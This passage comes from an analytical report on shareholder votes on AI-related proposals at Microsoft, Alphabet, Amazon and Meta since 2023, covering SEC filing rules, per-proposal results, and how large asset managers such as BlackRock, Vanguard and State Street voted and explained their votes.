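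Companies can also choose to keep the federal standards. In September 2026, at the request of Paul Chesser of the National Legal and Policy Center, Microsoft agreed to keep the existing eligibility thresholds through 2027, whatever the SEC decides, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026). The agreement lasts only a year, and Microsoft's public statement covers who may file but not which subjects it would accept. Chesser's group made similar requests to Oracle and Procter & Gamble, whose board opposed the idea as premature.

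### How the rules shape the voting record

The AI proposals that reached a vote don't show everything shareholders wanted to ask for. Companies excluded few of the AI proposals that became public, so most of the selection probably happened earlier, when filers decided what to request. A filer who fears exclusion for micromanagement has good reason to ask for a report instead of a limit on training or a delay to a release. Some shareholders may therefore have wanted such restrictions even though few came to a vote.

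The voting record also omits withdrawn proposals, which can include successful requests where the company agreed to publish what the filer wanted. The refiling thresholds remove unpopular proposals, which tends to raise average support in later years. At Alphabet and Meta, the thresholds can also remove proposals that many outside shareholders supported.

Average support in 2025 and 2026 is hard to compare because the mix of proposals changed along with investors' views. Following one proposal at one company is safer. For example, support for the data-centre proposal at Amazon fell from 20.1% to 18.4%, which can't be due to a change in the mix of proposals.

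## What have shareholders asked for on AI, and how did the votes go?

Shareholders of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have voted on at least 27 AI proposals since December 2023, and all 27 failed. The most popular one, at Microsoft in December 2024, asked for a report on how the company obtains its AI training data and received 36% of the vote. The only proposal known to have won a majority of independent shareholders' votes asked Meta to report on AI-generated misinformation. In May 2024 it received 54% of those votes but 17% of all votes.

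### The results since December 2023

In the table, "support as voted" means the votes for a proposal divided by the votes for and against it. Microsoft calculates its results this way. Alphabet also counts abstentions in the total, so its official figures are slightly lower.

The Microsoft results come from the company's own vote counts in its *Current Report* (2023), its *Form 8-K* (2024) and the final results of its 2025 meeting. The 2024 results for the other companies come from *Investor Views on AI Oversight* (Stewart and Meng, 2025), a Morningstar study of 15 AI votes whose Microsoft figures match the company's filings. Most later results come from Glass Lewis, and the Alphabet results for 2026 are calculated from the vote counts in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*.

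Independent support excludes votes by founders, executives, directors and strategic investors, as in Stewart and Meng's study. Figures marked "about" are estimates. Those for Meta and Amazon are based on the assumption that independent shareholders cast the same share of the votes as in 2024. Those for Alphabet exclude only the shares of directors and executives, which gives lower figures than excluding all Class B shares. A dash means the filer's name appears in neither the vote counts nor the studies.

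| Meeting | Company | Request | Filer | As voted | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2023 | Microsoft | Report on AI misinformation | Arjuna Capital and a co-filer | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| May 2024 | Amazon | Board committee on AI and human rights | – | 10% | 11% |
| May 2024 | Meta | Report on AI misinformation | – | 17% | 54% |
| May 2024 | Meta | Human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising | – | 14% | 46% |
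| June 2024 | Alphabet | Audit committee duty to oversee AI | – | 7% | 19% |
| June 2024 | Alphabet | Report on AI misinformation | – | 18% | 46% |
| June 2024 | Alphabet | Human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising | – | 19% | 48% |
| Dec 2024 | Microsoft | Report on sources of training data | – | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| Dec 2024 | Microsoft | Report on AI misinformation | – | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| Dec 2024 | Microsoft | Report on AI tools for oil and gas | – | 9.7% | 9.7% |
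| Spring 2025 | Amazon | Report on data centres and climate targets | – | 20.1% | About 22% |
| Spring 2025 | Meta | Report on sources of training data | National Legal and Policy Center | 9.9% | About 32% |
| Spring 2025 | Alphabet | Report on sources of training data | National Legal and Policy Center | 12.4% | About 33% |
| Dec 2025 | Microsoft | Report on customers' misuse of AI and cloud services | About 60 shareholders | 26.3% | 26.3% |
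| Dec 2025 | Microsoft | Report on AI data usage | – | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| Dec 2025 | Microsoft | Report on AI tools for oil and gas | – | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Dec 2025 | Microsoft | Report on religious and political bias in AI | – | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Spring 2026 | Amazon | Report on data centres and climate targets | – | 18.4% | About 20% |
| Spring 2026 | Amazon | Workers' advisory council on AI | – | 0.001% | Near zero |
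| Spring 2026 | Meta | Report on data centres and climate targets | – | 6.9% | About 22% |
| Spring 2026 | Meta | Report on sources of training data | National Legal and Policy Center | 10.2% | About 33% |
| June 2026 | Alphabet | Report on climate goals and data centres | Trillium and others | 7.4% | About 20% |
| June 2026 | Alphabet | Report on water use and AI | Inspire Investing | 1.5% | About 4% |
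| June 2026 | Alphabet | Audit committee duty to oversee AI | SHARE, for a church pension plan | 3.7% | About 10% |
| June 2026 | Alphabet | Report on AI misinformation | Vancity Investment Management | 9.3% | About 25% |
| June 2026 | Alphabet | Report on sources of training data | National Legal and Policy Center | 12.3% | About 33% |
| June 2026 | Alphabet | Report on data privacy | Zevin Asset Management | 6.0% | About 16% |

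The ten proposals from spring 2026 averaged 7.6% support, the same as Glass Lewis's average for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta that season, so the list for 2026 is probably complete. That list includes the data privacy proposal at Alphabet, which was only partly about AI. The list for spring 2025 is incomplete. Its three proposals averaged 14.1%, but Glass Lewis's average was 9.8%, so shareholders must also have voted on some less popular AI proposals.

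Nvidia is missing from the table. Stewart and Meng's 15 votes include none at Nvidia, and Glass Lewis does not name it among the companies that faced AI proposals in 2025 and 2026. Neither source covers all of Nvidia's ballots, but if it had any AI proposals, they attracted little notice.

AI proposals won even more support at two companies outside this group than at Microsoft. A request for a report on the use and oversight of AI got 43% of the vote at Netflix in June 2024, and a similar one had got 38% at Apple in February. Filers chose several media companies that year, probably because AI had been a central issue in the 2023 strikes by Hollywood actors and writers. Outside the technology and media sectors, filers have asked Chipotle and Walmart about AI's effects on workers, Berkshire Hathaway for a board committee on AI, and the Southern Company, a power utility, about the cost of data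 centres.

### Misinformation and targeted advertising

Arjuna Capital (2023), an American investment firm, asked Microsoft for a yearly report on misinformation produced or spread through AI. It would cover the risks to Microsoft's business and to public welfare, any steps the company planned to take, and how well those steps worked. Microsoft could leave out confidential information and keep the cost reasonable. Many AI proposals include these conditions, which make it harder for a board to dismiss the request as intrusive.

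Meta and Alphabet shareholders voted on almost the same proposal in 2024. Independent support was 54% at Meta and 46% at Alphabet, but 21% and 19% in Microsoft's two votes. One possible reason for the gap is that Meta runs social networks and Alphabet owns YouTube, so misinformation is a larger part of their business risk. Another is that outside shareholders are more willing to oppose a board that founders control, since they can't replace its members.

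The 2024 proposals on advertising asked Meta and Alphabet to publish a human rights impact assessment, conducted by an independent third party, of the AI systems that choose which advertisements each user sees. Independent support was 46% at Meta and 48% at Alphabet, nearly the same as for the misinformation proposals. But targeted advertising is an older use of AI than chatbots and has little to do with how companies train frontier models.

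### Sources of training data

The report that the National Legal and Policy Center requested at Alphabet in 2025 would come out every year, describe what Alphabet does about the risks of using outside data improperly in its AI, and explain how it measures the results. The full text is in PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. (PRI is an investor network that keeps a database of shareholder proposals.)

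The group's argument was mainly about privacy, and investors of almost any political view could find something in it to agree with. It pointed to an Irish inquiry into one of Alphabet's AI models and to the settlement of a lawsuit that sought at least $5 billion over Google's tracking of people browsing in private mode. It also raised Google's links to US intelligence agencies.

That may explain why the proposal did far better than others from conservative groups. On Alphabet's 2026 ballot, it received 12.3% of the vote, while the National Center for Public Policy Research's proposal on viewpoint diversity and the Heritage Foundation's on politicized content moderation each got about 0.2%. At Microsoft, the proposal on AI's bias against religious or political views got 0.7%. Investors seem to care more about what a proposal asks for than about its filer's politics.

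Microsoft's 2024 proposal uses nearly the same words, as PRI's *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability* shows, so the same group very likely wrote it. It received 36.2% support, the highest in the table, but abstentions were unusually high at 217 million votes, compared with 75 million on the misinformation proposal at the same meeting. Counting abstentions, support was 34.7%.

### Board oversight

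Requests to change how a board oversees AI have won less support than most requests for reports. A 2026 shareholder proposal at Alphabet would have made the audit committee, which normally supervises accounts and risk, formally responsible for AI. According to PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, the committee would have overseen the development and use of AI, reviewed how Alphabet applied its AI policies, and discussed important matters with the full board.

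SHARE, a Canadian organization that works with institutional investors, filed the proposal on behalf of the United Church of Canada's pension plan. It argued that Alphabet left a gap in oversight when it removed civil and human rights from the written duties of two board committees in October 2025. It also noted that Microsoft, Cisco and others had already given AI oversight to a committee. Alphabet's board replied that it had enough technical expertise and had just created a Risk and Compliance Committee.

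The proposal received 3.7% of the vote, or about 10% of the independent vote. Glass Lewis suggests that investors don't like to override a board unless the filer has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. Some may also have thought that audit committees already have too much to do. The low support is therefore only weak evidence that investors think Alphabet oversees AI well.

In 2024, Amazon shareholders voted on a proposal for a new board committee on AI and human rights, which could have met employees, customers and suppliers and hired its own experts. The proposal received 10% support. In 2026, a proposal for a workers' advisory council on AI received 0.001% support. Glass Lewis doesn't explain the figure, but a proposal could get a result that low if it was raised at the meeting itself, after most shareholders had voted by proxy.

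### Energy, climate and water

The shareholder proposal on data centres at Amazon has had the most support of any environmental request in the table. In 2026, 18.4% supported it. The filers ask Amazon to explain how AI and data centres will affect its ability to meet its existing targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. They don't ask it to build fewer data centres or set a stricter target.

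Similar proposals got 7.4% of the vote at Alphabet and 6.9% at Meta. Most of the difference is due to the founders' votes, since support among outside investors was about 20% at all three companies.

The proposal at Alphabet on the water its AI uses did much worse, with about 4% of the independent vote. Alphabet's board said its sustainability reports already covered the subject, but it gave a similar answer on climate, where independent support was about five times as high. Inspire Investing, which filed the water proposal, is one of four filers on that ballot that *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* classes as conservative advocacy groups.

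Shareholder proposals at Microsoft asked for a report on the risks of providing customers with AI tools for finding and producing fossil fuels. They received 9.7% of the vote in 2024 and 8.8% in 2025.

### Military and government use

A 2025 shareholder proposal at Microsoft on customers' misuse of its technology received 26.3% of the vote, a high result for a first vote. It asked the board to report on how effective the company's human rights due diligence was, meaning the checks it makes to find and prevent harm. IPJC (2026), a peace and justice centre that Catholic religious communities support, published the text of this year's version, which asks for a report on how well these checks prevent, identify and deal with uses of Microsoft's AI and cloud services that violate human rights or the laws of war.

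The filers' main example is Israel's military. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement supporting the proposal, says that an Israeli intelligence unit stored mass surveillance data on Palestinians in Microsoft's cloud. According to the filers, Microsoft's first review missed this, and a second found it only after press reports. The filers also cite a Chinese surveillance company and US immigration enforcement.

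In 2025, Microsoft's board called the report unnecessary because the company already followed United Nations principles and outside experts had evaluated its checks, according to The National's *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal* (2025). Of the two large proxy advisers, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) recommended voting for the proposal and Glass Lewis recommended voting against it. GeekWire described ISS's support as rare for a first-time filing.

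JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League, campaigned against the proposal. The ADL called it discriminatory and said its filers had designed it to target Israel. Some shareholders may therefore have voted on the conflict rather than on Microsoft's checks, which makes the result harder to interpret than a vote on, say, training data.

An individual shareholder's proposal at the same meeting got slightly more support, at 27.5%. It asked for a report on building data centres in countries with serious human rights problems, such as Saudi Arabia. The table leaves it out because the request, as given in PRI's *Report on Data Operations in Human Rights Hotspots at Microsoft Corporation*, is about cloud data centres in general and doesn't mention AI.

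As of early December 2026, the misuse proposal is due for a second vote at Microsoft's meeting on 8 December. The lead filer is the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, a Catholic order, joined by 55 other shareholders. Together they own more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, compared with $80 million for the previous year's group, but this is still less than 0.01% of the company.

According to AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026), the other three shareholder proposals concern climate reporting, data centres in conflict regions, and separating the roles of chairman and chief executive. The board opposes all four.

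None of the three 2025 proposals with AI in their titles is on the new ballot. All three fell below the SEC's thresholds for refiling, assuming the votes in the table are the only ones on their subjects. The bias proposal got 0.7% and needed 5%. The data proposal got 13.4% and the oil-and-gas proposal got 8.8%, and both needed 15%. The National Legal and Policy Center instead used its 2026 filing at Microsoft to secure the agreement on filing rights (Mr. CorpGov, 2026, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*).

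The misuse proposal needs 15% support this time to return to the ballot. The data-centre proposal needs 25% because it has been voted on at least three times. Its support fell from 33.6% in 2023 to 32.0% in 2024 and 27.5% in 2025. If it falls by another 4.5 points, Microsoft will be able to exclude it.

### Who files the proposals

Most of the known filers are small investors with a cause. Of the ten shareholder proposals on Alphabet's 2026 ballot, six came from faith-based, labour-linked or values-based investors and four from conservative groups, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*. Trillium, Zevin and Vancity manage money for clients who want their investments to reflect social or environmental values. The 2024 request at Apple came from the union federation AFL-CIO.

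Faith groups file some of the best-supported technology proposals. The Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace asked Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments, for a human rights impact assessment. A member of the congregation, quoted by Investor Advocates for Social Justice, said 56% of non-insider investors voted for it. If that figure is right, a majority of outside investors backed a request about government use, as a majority did for the misinformation report at Meta.

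A filer's own shares add very little to the result, so a proposal needs votes from investors who had no part in writing it. Broad wording helps to win them. A request for a report on "public welfare" can attract both a pension fund worried about lawsuits and a religious order worried about surveillance, even if they would disagree about what the company should do next.

### Is support falling?

Glass Lewis reports that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The 2024 figure is hard to reconcile with Stewart and Meng's study, in which the six votes at those companies average 14% and none was above 19%.

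Adding a few other proposals wouldn't easily close the gap. The number of AI proposals at the three companies first reached ten in 2026, so there were at most nine in 2024, three more than these six. Those three would have needed about 36% each, nearly twice the highest vote any of the six got, which was 19% at Alphabet.

The 11 votes that Stewart and Meng list for the year to June 2024, including Apple, Netflix, Warner Bros. Discovery and Chipotle, average 20.9%, which is closer to Glass Lewis's 21.4% for 2024. Glass Lewis's figure may therefore cover more than the three companies, although its article describes all three averages as if they covered the same ones. Replacing 21.4% with 14% still leaves a decline, but a much smaller one.

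The mix of proposals also affects the averages. In 2026, the proposals for a workers' council at Amazon and a water report at Alphabet received almost no support. Without those two, the 2026 average would have been 9.3%, close to 2025's 9.8%, though the 2025 average may include some unpopular proposals too.

Comparing each proposal with its own earlier result avoids this problem:

| Company and request | Earlier vote | Later vote | Change in points |
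|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, training data | 36.2% (Dec 2024) | 13.4% (Dec 2025) | −22.8 |
| Alphabet, misinformation | 18% (2024) | 9.3% (2026) | About −9 |
| Alphabet, audit committee duty | 7% (2024) | 3.7% (2026) | About −3 |
| Microsoft, misinformation | 21.2% (Dec 2023) | 18.7% (Dec 2024) | −2.5 |
| Amazon, data centres and climate | 20.1% (2025) | 18.4% (2026) | −1.7 |
| Microsoft, AI for oil and gas | 9.7% (Dec 2024) | 8.8% (Dec 2025) | −1.0 |
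| Alphabet, climate goals | 8.2% (2025) | 7.3% (2026) | −0.9 |
| Alphabet, training data | 12.4% (2025) | 12.3% (2026) | −0.1 |
| Meta, training data | 9.9% (2025) | 10.2% (2026) | +0.3 |

The figures for Alphabet's climate proposal include abstentions. Some requests also changed a little between votes. For example, Microsoft's data proposal had a new title the second time, and Alphabet's audit committee proposal put more weight on human rights.

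Support fell in eight of the nine cases, by a median of 1.7 points. In the four comparisons between spring 2025 and spring 2026, it fell by an average of only 0.6 points, so support at the spring meetings was nearly stable over that year. The two Alphabet proposals whose comparisons start in 2024 lost about half their support. By BlackRock's count, median support for environmental and social proposals at US companies also fell by about half over the same two years.

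The 36.2% support for the data proposal at Microsoft looks like an exception. Apple shareholders voted on almost the same request 11 weeks later and gave it 12%, close to the support it got at Microsoft the next year. In the eight comparisons that don't involve the Microsoft data proposal, support fell by an average of about 2 percentage points.

Support for AI proposals started relatively high. The 15 votes in Stewart and Meng's study had average independent support of 30%, nearly twice the 16% for 400 environmental and social proposals in the year to June 2024. Support has fallen since 2024, but by much less than Glass Lewis's averages suggest, and most of the fall at the spring meetings happened before 2026. Proposals on new topics can still do well; Microsoft's misuse proposal received 26.3% in December 2025.

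### Proposals on catastrophic risk

None of the 27 requests in the table is about losing control of AI, its use to cause mass casualties, or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The same is true of the three other votes in Stewart and Meng's study, at Netflix, Warner Bros. Discovery and Chipotle, and of the two at Apple. Someone may still have filed a proposal on catastrophic risk, because Glass Lewis also counted AI proposals at IBM, Block, Shopify and Tesla without describing them, and smaller companies may have had others.

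Some filers have had wider dangers in mind. The notes to Arjuna Capital's 2023 proposal cite a news story in which OpenAI's Sam Altman said he was a little scared of AI. GeekWire's *Nirvana's Krist Novoselic and other Microsoft shareholders press company on AI safety* framed the proposal as an AI safety issue, but the requested report would have covered only misinformation.

The proposals on board oversight come closest to addressing dangerous models, because a committee responsible for all of Alphabet's AI development could also examine those models. These proposals are among the least popular in the table. In 2023 and 2024, Microsoft shareholders also voted on a proposal for a report on the risks of weapons development. About 15% supported it each time, but its title doesn't mention AI.

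Companies whose main business is frontier AI have only just become subject to such proposals. The SEC requires shareholders to hold their shares for at least a year before filing, so someone who first bought Anthropic's shares when it listed can't file a proposal there until November 2027. The equivalent date for SpaceX is June 2027.

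## How did the largest asset managers vote on AI proposals?

Between December 2023 and February 2025, shareholders of eight US companies voted on 15 proposals about AI. BlackRock supported one of them, and Vanguard and State Street supported none. European asset managers supported about three quarters of the proposals on average. In December 2024, BlackRock and Vanguard voted against a proposal at Microsoft that would probably have passed if both had supported it.

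### Fifteen proposals and 35 managers

These figures come from Stewart and Meng's Morningstar study of how 20 US and 15 European managers voted in the 15 votes. They used Morningstar's database, public filings and the managers' own disclosures, up to 7 May 2025. Because one manager's funds can vote differently, they recorded how the majority voted, and marked a vote as split if at least 40% of the funds went against that majority. A manager's support rate is the number of proposals it voted for divided by the number it voted on.

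Average support for AI proposals among the largest asset managers was 30% in the United States and 77% in Europe. On the seven proposals that at least 30% of independent shareholders supported, it was 41% in the United States and 84% in Europe.

Most US managers had not yet published their votes for the year to June 2025, so the study includes many of their votes on only the first 11 proposals. The last four, three at Microsoft and one at Apple, had less support in Europe than the rest. On the first 11 alone, the same method gives average support of about 31% among the US managers and 85% among the European ones, so the missing votes don't explain the gap.

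US managers varied far more than European ones in their support for AI proposals. MFS supported 9 of 11, Fidelity 8 of 10 and Principal 11 of 15, while Vanguard, State Street, Dimensional, Dodge & Cox and Goldman Sachs supported none. Dodge & Cox picks its own stocks, so opposition wasn't limited to index managers.

In Europe, Allianz Global Investors, Amundi, Candriam and Nordea supported every proposal they voted on. Schroders had the lowest support rate, at 43%. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, supported 9 of 15 proposals, or 60%. All 15 European managers supported five of the proposals: the 2024 request for a report on Apple's use of AI, and the requests on misinformation and targeted advertising at Meta and Alphabet.

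The averages give every firm equal weight, so MFS counts as much as Vanguard. If they were weighted by the number of shares each firm votes, US support would probably be well below 30%, because the three largest index managers supported almost none of the proposals.

### How each manager voted

The table shows 13 of the 15 votes and leaves out those at Chipotle and Warner Bros. Discovery. Geode runs index funds for Fidelity and votes separately from Fidelity's other funds. Legal & General is a large British index fund manager. A dash means the study has no vote for that manager.

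| Company and request | BlackRock | Vanguard | State Street | Geode | Norges | Legal & General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, misinformation (Dec 2023) | Against | Against | Against | Against | For | Against |
| Apple, use of AI (Feb 2024) | Against | Against | Against | Against | For | For |
| Amazon, board committee (May 2024) | Against | Against | Against | Against | Against | For |
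| Meta, misinformation (May 2024) | Against | Against | Against | For | For | For |
| Meta, targeted advertising (May 2024) | Against | Against | Against | For | For | For |
| Netflix, use of AI (June 2024) | Against | Against | Against | For | For | For |
| Alphabet, audit committee duty (June 2024) | Against | Against | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Alphabet, misinformation (June 2024) | Against | Against | Against | Against | For | For |
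| Alphabet, targeted advertising (June 2024) | **For** | Against | Against | Against | For | For |
| Microsoft, training data (Dec 2024) | Against | Against | Abstained | – | Against | For |
| Microsoft, misinformation (Dec 2024) | Against | Against | Against | – | For | Against |
| Microsoft, AI for oil and gas (Dec 2024) | Against | Against | Against | – | Against | Against |
| Apple, training data (Feb 2025) | Against | Against | Against | – | Against | For |

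BlackRock supported only one proposal, which asked Alphabet for an independent assessment of how its AI-driven advertising affects human rights. BlackRock acknowledged what Alphabet had already done but thought a vote in favour "may accelerate company's progress on material social issues". Nine days earlier, it had voted against nearly the same request at Meta, saying that Meta already disclosed enough. Geode supported the request at Meta and opposed the one at Alphabet.

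A proposal on misinformation at Meta is the only one known to have won a majority of independent votes, and none of the Big Three voted for it. It received 54% of the independent votes. If the Big Three cast about a fifth of those votes, about 68% of the rest (54 ÷ 80) were in favour.

Fidelity's funds split on several votes. At Alphabet, the index funds that Geode runs for Fidelity voted against the reports on misinformation and advertising, while Fidelity's other funds voted for them. A customer with money in both an index fund and an actively managed fund could therefore have had votes cast on their behalf for and against the same report.

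### Votes since February 2025

Stewart and Meng's record ends with Apple's 2025 meeting. The managers' published totals, together with the results, settle some of the later votes.

Vanguard's *2025 Annual Report Investment Stewardship* states that its funds supported none of the 241 environmental and social proposals they considered at US companies in calendar 2025. The funds therefore supported none of that year's proposals at Amazon on data centres, at Meta and Alphabet on training data, or at Microsoft on customers' misuse of AI, unless Vanguard classed one of these as a governance proposal. The total excludes votes under Investor Choice, which lets investors in some Vanguard index funds pick a different voting policy.

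BlackRock reported supporting one of 318 environmental and social proposals worldwide in the year to June 2026. That proposal was in the Americas, and BlackRock may have abstained rather than voted for it, because the total counts abstentions as support. The year included Microsoft's December 2025 meeting and the spring 2026 meetings of Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, so BlackRock supported at most one of the AI proposals at those four companies that it classed as environmental or social.

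The 2026 proposal on Alphabet's audit committee may fall outside that total, since BlackRock classifies changes to a board committee's charter as governance. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* reports 461 million votes for the proposal. If BlackRock had voted 73% of its 442 million Class A shares in favour, it would have provided about 320 million of those votes, or 70%. That is possible but unlikely, especially as BlackRock opposed a similar proposal in 2024.

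The same arithmetic rules out support for the least popular proposals:

- **Water use at Alphabet, June 2026.** Only 185 million votes were in favour, fewer than BlackRock alone would have cast.
- **Political and religious bias at Microsoft, December 2025.** The proposal received 0.7% support. State Street, the smallest of the Big Three, has about 4% of the votes.
- **Workers' council at Amazon, spring 2026.** Support was 0.001%, so none of the Big Three can have voted for it.

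The data-centre proposal at Amazon received 18.4% of the vote in 2026. The Big Three together hold somewhat under a fifth of Amazon's shares, so if all three had supported the proposal, they would have accounted for nearly all of the votes in favour. *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (Insurance Journal, 2026), published around the time of the vote, reports that all three had pulled back from supporting such measures.

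Vanguard's two new stewardship teams have separate policies, and Vanguard says it wants more diverse voices in proxy voting. Its 2025 report ends before the teams took over, so it doesn't show whether they voted differently on AI proposals at Amazon, Meta or Alphabet in the spring of 2026. The teams first vote their separate shares of Vanguard's Microsoft stake at Microsoft's meeting on 8 December 2026.

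### AI votes and the managers' wider records

If a manager opposes nearly all environmental and social proposals, we can learn little about its view of AI from its vote against an AI proposal. Khaliq and Smith provide figures on votes on environmental and social proposals for comparison, taken from Form N-PX filings. They work for the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a coalition of religious and other investors that wants managers to support more such proposals. The figures cover US companies in the year to June 2025 and exclude proposals that Khaliq and Smith identified as opposing environmental or social measures, such as demands to end a diversity programme.

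In the table, the environmental and social counts are calculated from Khaliq and Smith's percentages.

| Manager | AI proposals supported, Dec 2023 to Feb 2025 | Environmental and social proposals supported, US companies, year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | 0 of 15 | 0 of 213 |
| State Street | 0 of 15 | 24 of 213 (11%) |
| BlackRock | 1 of 15 (7%) | 6 of 220 (3%) |
| Geode | 4 of 11 (36%) | 5 of 204 (2%) |
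| Nuveen | 5 of 11 (45%) | 73 of 198 (37%) |
| Northern Trust | 7 of 15 (47%) | 66 of 200 (33%) |
| Fidelity | 8 of 10 (80%) | 21 of 214 (10%) |

Vanguard opposed every environmental and social proposal, including those on AI. State Street's lack of support for any AI proposal is harder to explain, because it supported about one in nine environmental and social proposals and voted against about 11% of the directors up for election at US companies, compared with 3% for both BlackRock and Vanguard. It abstained on the proposal about Microsoft's training data, which suggests that it took that one more seriously. There were only 15 AI proposals, so State Street's record could partly be chance. A manager with a one-in-nine chance of supporting each proposal would support none of them about one time in six.

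Fidelity and Geode appear to favour AI proposals much more than other proposals, but most of their AI votes came a year earlier than their other votes in the table. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (2026), average support for environmental and social proposals at large and medium-sized US companies was falling during this period, from 18.8% in the 2023 proxy year to 11.6% in 2025, while support for governance proposals stayed at about 30%.

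The difference is smaller when the votes compared are closer in time. Among proposals with at least 30% independent support, US managers backed 41% of those on AI and 35% of all environmental and social ones in the year to June 2024. Stewart and Meng conclude that US managers see AI oversight as more financially important than many other topics. They may be right, but the sample has only seven AI proposals, so one changed vote moves a manager's rate by 14 points.

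European managers' average support was 84% for well-supported AI proposals, compared with 96% for well-supported environmental and social proposals generally. Stewart and Meng think European managers see AI as less clear-cut than climate or human rights. The gap between the two continents was 43 points for AI proposals, narrower than the 61 points for the wider category.

BlackRock's most recent support rate is even lower, though it covers companies worldwide. In the year to June 2026, BlackRock supported one of 318 environmental and social proposals, or 0.3%. It says 61 of them asked companies to do less about environmental and social risks, and it supported none of those, so the rate without them is one in 257. In the same year, it supported 87 of 664 governance proposals, or 13%, often because they strengthened minority shareholders' rights. BlackRock is therefore willing to vote against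 a board, but hardly ever on environmental and social proposals, which include most AI proposals.

### The reasons managers gave

BlackRock published reasons for 13 of its 14 votes against AI proposals in the Morningstar study, mostly in stock sentences. For nine, it said the company's policies or disclosure were already adequate or improving. For the other four, it said in a single sentence that the request was "not clearly defined, too prescriptive", beyond shareholders' role or too constraining. Readers can't tell which of these objections applied to the Netflix proposal, for example.

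BlackRock gave mainly the same two kinds of reason for rejecting environmental and social proposals in general. In the year to June 2026, it rejected 161 because the company already had a process for dealing with the risk, 90 because they were too prescriptive, and 72 because they lacked economic merit. It rejected some proposals for more than one of these reasons.

Vanguard explained its vote on the training-data proposal at Apple in more detail. Before the 2025 meeting, its stewardship team spoke to Apple's executives and an independent director about how the board oversaw AI. The team also reviewed what Apple had published about its AI principles, its models and the data used to train them. Apple had expanded this material in 2024, when it launched Apple Intelligence. Vanguard concluded that Apple had already published much of what the proposal asked for.

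Aviva, a British manager, read the same proposal differently. It pointed to a lawsuit over recordings made by Apple's Siri and to copyright cases against OpenAI, Apple's partner, and said a report would help shareholders see how Apple managed these risks. Apple's existing documents could meet Vanguard's test, which was whether Apple had disclosed enough about its approach, without meeting Aviva's, which was whether shareholders could judge the risk.

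European managers disagreed with each other most at Microsoft in December 2024. Aberdeen, Fidelity International, Legal & General and UBS opposed the proposal for a report on misinformation and supported the one on training data. Aviva, Norges and Schroders did the reverse. Legal & General called Microsoft "a leader in its disclosures" on the risks of generative AI, while Aviva saw "gaps in the Company's reporting" on misinformation, especially on how well Microsoft's measures worked.

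These reasons also help explain why a request for a misinformation report won 54% of independent votes at Meta but only about 20% at Microsoft. Aberdeen supported the request at Meta, which it thought was "insufficiently prepared" for the amount of AI-generated content that others might post. It opposed the request at Microsoft, first because the company had promised a yearly transparency report on AI and later because it had published one.

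Some managers voted in favour for reasons beyond the risk to the company. Candriam wanted technology companies to be "as transparent as possible" about AI, and argued that openness at Apple could raise the standard for the industry. Norges said boards should account for the wider environmental and social consequences of their companies' products. Others, including Allianz Global Investors, mostly said that a report would help shareholders assess a risk to the company.

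Some of these reasons are not independent opinions. On six proposals, Stewart and Meng attribute identical wording to Allianz Global Investors, Candriam and Principal. The most likely explanation is that all three copied a proxy adviser's text. The study also repeats Legal & General's and Schroders' objections to the audit committee proposal at Alphabet under the advertising proposal, which its own vote tables show both managers supported.

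Stewart and Meng found no published reason for a vote that dismissed AI as immaterial (too unimportant to affect the company financially). Schroders came closest when it opposed a proposal for a report on automation at Chipotle, partly because it saw no material risks to the workforce "in the near-term". At Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery, it objected instead that a report could reveal commercially sensitive information.

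The finding covers only managers that explained their votes, and the study quotes no reasons from State Street or Vanguard. In its report, Vanguard says that many of the 241 proposals it rejected in 2025 were too prescriptive or weren't justified by the topic's financial importance to the company. Vanguard doesn't say whether any of those were about AI. The managers that published reasons were discussing misinformation, data and advertising, so they may think differently about more dangerous uses of AI.

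### Could BlackRock and Vanguard have passed the Microsoft proposal?

Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling founder. The closest vote on an AI proposal at either company was in December 2024, on a proposal about Microsoft's use of training data. It received 36.2% support, excluding abstentions. BlackRock and Vanguard voted against it, and State Street abstained.

With abstentions counted, 34.7% of the votes were in favour, about 61.2% were against, and 4.1% were abstentions, State Street's among them.

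Vanguard held 9.7% of Microsoft's stock. If each of the Big Three voted 73% of its shares, the group's average according to Brav and Li, and turnout was 80%, Vanguard cast 8.8% of the votes, BlackRock 7.4% and State Street 3.8%. State Street's estimated share is close to the 4.1% that abstained, so it probably accounted for most of the abstentions. The misinformation proposal at the same meeting, which State Street voted against, drew only about a third as many abstentions.

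If BlackRock and Vanguard had voted in favour and State Street had still abstained, the result would have been

(34.7 + 7.4 + 8.8) ÷ (100 − 4.1) = 53%

The proposal would have passed. The same calculation gives the other possible results:

| Managers that switch to voting for | Estimated result |
|---|---|
| None (actual result) | 36% |
| State Street | 39% |
| BlackRock | 44% |
| Vanguard | 45% |
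| BlackRock and Vanguard | 53% |
| All three | 55% |

So neither BlackRock nor Vanguard could have passed the proposal alone, even with State Street's help.

The margin is small enough for the assumptions to matter. At 90% turnout, the two managers' votes would have brought support to 51%. Using the lower estimate of Vanguard's holding, 7.1%, also gives 51%. With both changes, support would have been 49% and the proposal would have failed. But the lower estimate covers only one part of Vanguard, and Vanguard still voted through a single team in 2024, so 53% is the better guess. The figures for the holdings are more recent than the vote, although index managers' stakes in a company this large tend to change slowly.

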